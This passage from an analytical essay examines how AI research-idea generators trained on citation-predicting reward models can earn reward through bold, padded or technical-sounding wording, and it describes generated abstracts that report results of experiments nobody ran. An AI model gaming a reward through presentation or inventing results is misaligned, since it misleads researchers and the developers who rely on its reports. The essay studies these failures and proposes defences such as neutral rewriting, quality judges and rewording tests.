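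Even a weak preference in the judge can influence the generator. Suppose half the ideas in a group of eight are boldly worded, and the judge picks the bold one in 55 per cent of mixed pairs and otherwise chooses at random. The bold ideas' normalised rewards will average about 0.3 higher than the others'. Over thousands of groups, the random part tends to cancel out and the effect of the preference adds up.

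Replacing wins with numerical scores would not solve the problem by itself. Four ideas with scores of 4.50, 4.51, 4.52 and 4.53 would get the same four normalised rewards as in the table, because dividing by the standard deviation enlarges small gaps.

### What the judge might be responding to

Tong and colleagues checked whether their judges relied only on famous authors, leading universities or popular topics. They assembled 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subject and quarter of the year. They also assembled 245 pairs in which the two papers' titles and abstracts had similar meanings. On both sets, the two main judges were 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points more accurate than the same models before training.

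Neither test controls for wording, and the paper's appendices don't describe one that does. A scientist may write more confidently about her best work, so even among her own papers the judge could learn to associate confident wording with citations. To control for wording, a test would have to change a paper's text while keeping the research the same.

Some of the judge's written reasoning suggests that wording matters. When comparing a new method for training language models with a method for generating training data, the judge treated the words "stable, efficient, and performant" in the first abstract as a sign that the method solved a known problem, though any author can add those adjectives. The judge also gave better reasons, such as the method's use in a major family of models. Its written reasoning may not reflect what decided the answer.

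However, the judge must have learned more than to favour bold wording. It correctly picked the higher-rated of two ICLR submissions 88.5 per cent of the time, even though Qiu and colleagues found that ICLR reviewers did not favour bold abstracts. This test was fairly easy, because it used only papers rated in the top or bottom tenth for their year.

The tests of the generator also cannot distinguish better ideas from more appealing descriptions. Three other language models compared ideas from the trained generator with those from the original version, and the majority preferred the trained generator's 81.5 per cent of the time. One of the three called an idea "better-branded" as well as more elegant and fundamental.

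When Tong and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that had not been trained on citations, the generator still won 73.0 per cent of its comparisons, 8.5 percentage points fewer than with the citation-trained judge. Most of the gain over an even split therefore did not depend on training the judge on citations. The judge may already have been able to recognise good ideas, or the generator may have learned to write in a way that language models rate highly.

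The generator can also go beyond presentation and invent results, which a real paper's author cannot honestly do. It writes abstracts for studies that nobody has carried out, and these often report results anyway. One describes successful tests in mathematics, programming and science. The original version of the generator made similar claims, so they did not originate in training, but a judge that scores such claims as if they were true rewards exaggerating them.

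### Scoring ideas in five citation bands

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticise Tong and colleagues' approach for being sensitive to surface cues, such as the wording of results in an abstract. They trained their own reward model on short descriptions of research instead of the original abstracts.

They started with about 100,000 computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, half for the reward model and half for the generator. They told a language model to describe each paper's goal in one paragraph and its idea in another, and to leave out results, comparisons with earlier work and claims of superiority. Having the same model write every description also removed much of the original authors' style.

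The reward model learned to place each goal and idea in one of five bands, based on the paper's citations per year:

| Band | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Up to about 0.3 | 0 |
| Low | About 0.3 to 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

If a paper with 10 citations a year gained 10 per cent, it would have 11 and stay in the medium band. It would need a gain of 50 per cent to reach the next band. A 10 per cent gain would move a paper with 14 citations a year up, but if papers in the medium band are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about 9 per cent of them are close enough to the top to move up this way.

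The generator's reward, however, depends on the predicted band, and wording can change the prediction without changing real citations. The reward model predicted the correct band 48.0 per cent of the time and was within one band 90.6 per cent of the time. Many ideas probably lie near a boundary between predicted bands, where a few words could raise or lower the prediction.

If wording moves an idea into a higher band, the reward can be large. Suppose the generator writes four ideas for the same goal, and the reward model puts three in the medium band and the fourth, because of its wording, in the high band. After normalisation, the fourth gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. If all four stay in the same band, wording has no effect on the reward. The bands therefore remove many small rewards for wording, but they can make the remaining ones larger.

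Vocabulary alone partly predicts the band. A simple model that counted the words in the goal and idea, giving less weight to common ones, chose the correct band 36 per cent of the time, compared with about 20 per cent for guessing. Much of this accuracy must come from the topic. All the ideas in a group share a goal, so a popular goal cannot give one idea an advantage over the others, but an idea described in fashionable terms might still score higher.

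The safeguard also applied only to the papers that Kale and colleagues used to train the reward model. When the reward model scored the generator's own text during the generator's training, that text could still include the kinds of claim they had removed from the papers.

One of the trained generator's sample ideas, for a system that detects fake faces shown to a camera, claims state-of-the-art results on two test datasets, although nobody had run the experiment. It also introduces six abbreviations, such as MAViT for the system and MMFB for one of its parts. The untrained generator's idea for the same goal is vaguer and introduces none. Kale and colleagues argue that training made the ideas more specific, which is a real improvement if the details make sense. One example cannot show how much of the higher score came from the design and how much from the technical-sounding names.

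Three language models judged whether each generated idea was impactful compared with the idea in the original paper. By majority vote, 51.7 per cent of the trained generator's ideas passed, compared with 30.7 per cent for the untrained one. GPT-4.1 passed 81.8 per cent of the trained generator's ideas, while GPT-5.1 passed only 19.9 per cent. All three rated the trained generator higher, but Kale and colleagues acknowledge that such evaluators may have their own stylistic biases.

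### Long sentences and empty phrases

Kousha and Thelwall's 2026 study of 99,277 UK journal articles provides broader evidence that language models' scores vary with writing style. They averaged quality scores from three versions of ChatGPT, which saw only titles and abstracts, and compared them with human scores. The table shows how strongly each set of scores correlated with the abstract's average sentence length in words, for the articles that Thelwall scored himself (500 in each of six fields).

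| Field | ChatGPT's scores | Thelwall's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical medicine | 0.306 | 0.150 |
| Public health | 0.233 | 0.071 |
| Allied health professions | 0.239 | 0.077 |
| Psychology | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Biological sciences | 0.030 | −0.005 |
| Agriculture | 0.188 | 0.055 |

ChatGPT's scores were more strongly linked to long sentences than expert scores were in every field, although both links were negligible in biological sciences. In many of the other subjects studied, ChatGPT's scores were also more strongly linked to the length and complexity of abstracts.

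For the Flesch-Kincaid grade in clinical medicine, the study's text gives correlations of 0.329 for ChatGPT and 0.124 for the human scores, but its table gives 0.220 and 0.039. The text gives the table's figures for syllables per word, so the table probably shows the wrong measure. ChatGPT's correlation is about 0.2 higher in both pairs.

Part of the gap could arise because each ChatGPT score is the average of many attempts, while each human score is one person's judgement. Random error in the human scores would weaken their correlations. But in clinical medicine, error would have to make up about three quarters of the variation in Thelwall's scores to explain the whole gap for sentence length.

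Kousha and Thelwall did not change any abstracts, so they cannot say whether longer sentences cause higher scores. ChatGPT may give higher scores to complicated research, which authors tend to describe in longer sentences. They also asked ChatGPT about quality, not citations. If longer sentences do raise the scores, an agent trained on those scores would learn to write prose that is harder to read. Economists gave higher ratings to papers after editors had made them clearer, so the agent's predicted score could then rise while its real citations fell.

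In *ForeCite*, Hull and Bihlo (2025) trained models to predict a biomedical paper's monthly citations from its text, and examined the models' internal workings. They collected more than 900,000 papers from 2000 to 2024 and used up to 16 per cent of them for training. The best model's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.826 with the real figures.

They then measured how much the prediction would change if they slightly altered the numbers that represent each word inside the model. Words in the title and abstract had the most influence, and those in the main text had little. Empty phrases such as "In this article we" lowered the prediction, while words such as "additionally" and "moreover" often raised it by a smaller amount. An agent could delete the empty phrases and add the words that raise the prediction without changing the research.

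This method shows how the model responds to tiny changes, not what would happen if an author removed a phrase. The models also made good predictions without the title and abstract. When Hull and Bihlo left them out of training, the correlation fell by less than 0.02. Training on the full text alone might therefore reduce the benefit of polishing an abstract, although an agent could polish the full text too.

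A model trained on old papers also becomes less reliable on new ones. Hull and Bihlo trained their smallest model on papers published before 2023 and tested it on later ones. The correlation was 0.713 at first, then fell to 0.631 after a month and to 0.511 by April 2025. An agent always writes new papers, so its reward depends on the less reliable predictions. Hull and Bihlo warn of "citation hacking", in which authors adjust their style to raise a predicted score without improving the science.

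### Removing the wording before scoring

The simplest remedy is to limit length. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained idea generators on the preferences of individual researchers instead of citations. They deducted nothing for ideas of up to 2,000 characters, then an amount that rose steadily to 2 points at 4,000, so an idea lost 1 point for each 1,000 characters over 2,000. Training raised the average preference score by between 0.57 and 1.13 points in the three cases with reported figures, so 1,000 characters of padding above that threshold would have cancelled most or all of the gain.

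A length limit doesn't control which words an agent uses. "Revolutionary" is only four characters longer than "different", so an agent can easily make room for hype. A strict limit may also lead the agent to drop useful details, such as the number of patients.

Extraction, as Kale and colleagues used it, removes more, but it would have to apply to both the agent's text and the reward model's training papers. It also suits proposals better than finished papers. An extracted description of the text-message trial would include the question and the method but leave out the fall in missed appointments from 20 to 15 per cent, so a reward based on it would be the same whether the trial succeeded or failed.

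Neutral rewriting puts a text into plain wording, without changing its results, before the reward model scores it. In Gu and colleagues' system, a separate language model rewrites each idea, and the reward model scores only the new version. The rewriting model has instructions to remove hype and unsupported certainty without adding or changing any scientific content. It may keep words such as "first" when they are needed to state a fact.

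A second model, the quality judge, reads the original version and deducts up to 1 point for each of five kinds of weakness, including poor feasibility and claims that the evidence does not support. Reading the original lets it catch exaggeration that the rewriting would hide. The judge is instructed not to reward jargon or claims of novelty, but a more persuasively worded original might still lose fewer points for novelty or significance.

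To test the rewriting step, Gu and colleagues trained one generator with the full system and another without that step. GPT-5.6 Terra, the language model whose preferences were used to train both generators, compared their ideas for 76 research requests and chose the full system's idea for 45. If rewriting made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven, so chance could explain the result.

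The test may also have understated the effect of rewriting. Both generators already had instructions to use plain, restrained language, so there was probably less hype to remove. The test compared ideas by Terra's preference, which doesn't show whether the generator had learned to earn points through wording. If persuasive writing sways Terra's choices, they could even have favoured the version without rewriting.

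Removing the quality judge made a much bigger difference. The full system won 69 of 76 comparisons against a generator trained without that judge, even though this generator's training included neutral rewriting. The reward model was trained on Terra's ratings, yet Terra usually rejected ideas from the generator that relied on it without the extra checks. Neutral rewriting is therefore not enough to keep a predicted score in line with the preferences it is meant to predict. The comparison does not show whether the generator without the judge became worse during training or just improved less.

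Rewriting can also damage a paper's substance, as when GPT-3.5 removed a claim of mathematical proof. A reward model given only the edited version might score the paper too low. Gu and colleagues say they still need to evaluate how well their rewriting preserves content.

For a citation reward, developers should probably rewrite the training papers as well as the agent's own papers. Otherwise the reward model will learn from the original wording, including its hype, and then score texts in a style it has rarely seen. But rewriting cannot remove every effect of wording. If a bold abstract brought a paper extra citations, its count will still include them after the abstract is rewritten plainly, and the reward model may credit them to the paper's topic or method.

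### Rewording the same paper

Developers could measure how much wording affects a reward model's scores by rewriting the titles and abstracts of a few hundred papers. Each paper would have several versions, some plain, some promotional and some harder to read. People would check that every version reported the same facts with the same degree of certainty, so that any change in a paper's score would come from its wording.

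The results would need a benchmark, because better wording probably brings some real citations too. If the reward model predicts citation counts, developers can compare the change in its prediction with the estimated gain for real papers, which is about 10 per cent and unlikely to be more than 30 per cent. A model that predicts 60 per cent more citations for a bolder version of the same abstract almost certainly gives boldness too much weight.

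A judge that only picks which of two papers will be cited more needs a different test, because it would pick between two versions of the same paper even if the difference were trivial. Developers could have it compare each version with the same 100 papers from that field and year. A 10 per cent gain in real citations would lift a typical paper above about three more of them. If the judge picks the reworded version over 20 more, it is giving wording far too much weight.

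The test should include versions that another model has repeatedly revised to raise the score, with someone checking that the facts are unchanged. Ordinary paraphrases would not be a hard enough test, because an agent in training keeps any change that raises its score. The paraphrases in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment barely changed which papers GPT-5 mini cited, but they were not written to raise a score.

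Developers would also need to repeat the test as training goes on. A generator may start using a phrase that the test didn't include, such as a particular way of naming a method, in every abstract. To detect this, developers could rewrite a sample of the generator's latest papers in plain language and compare the scores before and after. If the gap keeps growing, more and more of the generator's reward is coming from presentation.

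### Should clear writing earn anything?

If the reward model scores only a neutrally rewritten version of a paper, an agent gets no credit for writing clearly, because the rewriting model will tidy up the agent's worst sentences. A confusing paper could then score as well as a clear one, and people who read the original would have to work harder to understand, check and use the study.

Some of the benefits of good writing would remain after the rewriting. The model can simplify the formal abstract of the text-message trial, but it cannot add the two percentages that appear only in the plain abstract. The plain abstract could still score higher, as it should, because it is more informative.

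Sentence structure, helpful examples and a sensible order would earn little or no reward. Developers could reward these separately by testing whether readers understand the original text. For the text-message trial, they might ask readers how many patients took part, what the researchers compared and how large the effect was. Students in Ryba and colleagues' study felt more confident as abstracts became easier but did not always answer more questions correctly, so rewarding correct answers is safer than rewarding an impression of clarity.

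The reward for clarity should have a maximum. Once readers can answer the questions, further polishing should earn nothing, or the agent will go back to competing on style. The full reward could be:

reward = score of the neutral version + clarity score (up to a maximum) − penalty for unsupported claims in the original

This is close to Gu and colleagues' design, with a test of understanding added. If language models take the test in place of human readers, the agent may learn to write text that suits those models, so people would still need to take it from time to time.

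For a citation reward, rewriting seems worthwhile despite its drawbacks, because an agent that can earn the same reward by rewording a paper or running a larger trial will reword the paper. A small, capped reward for clarity gives the agent a reason to write well without making style a substitute for better research.
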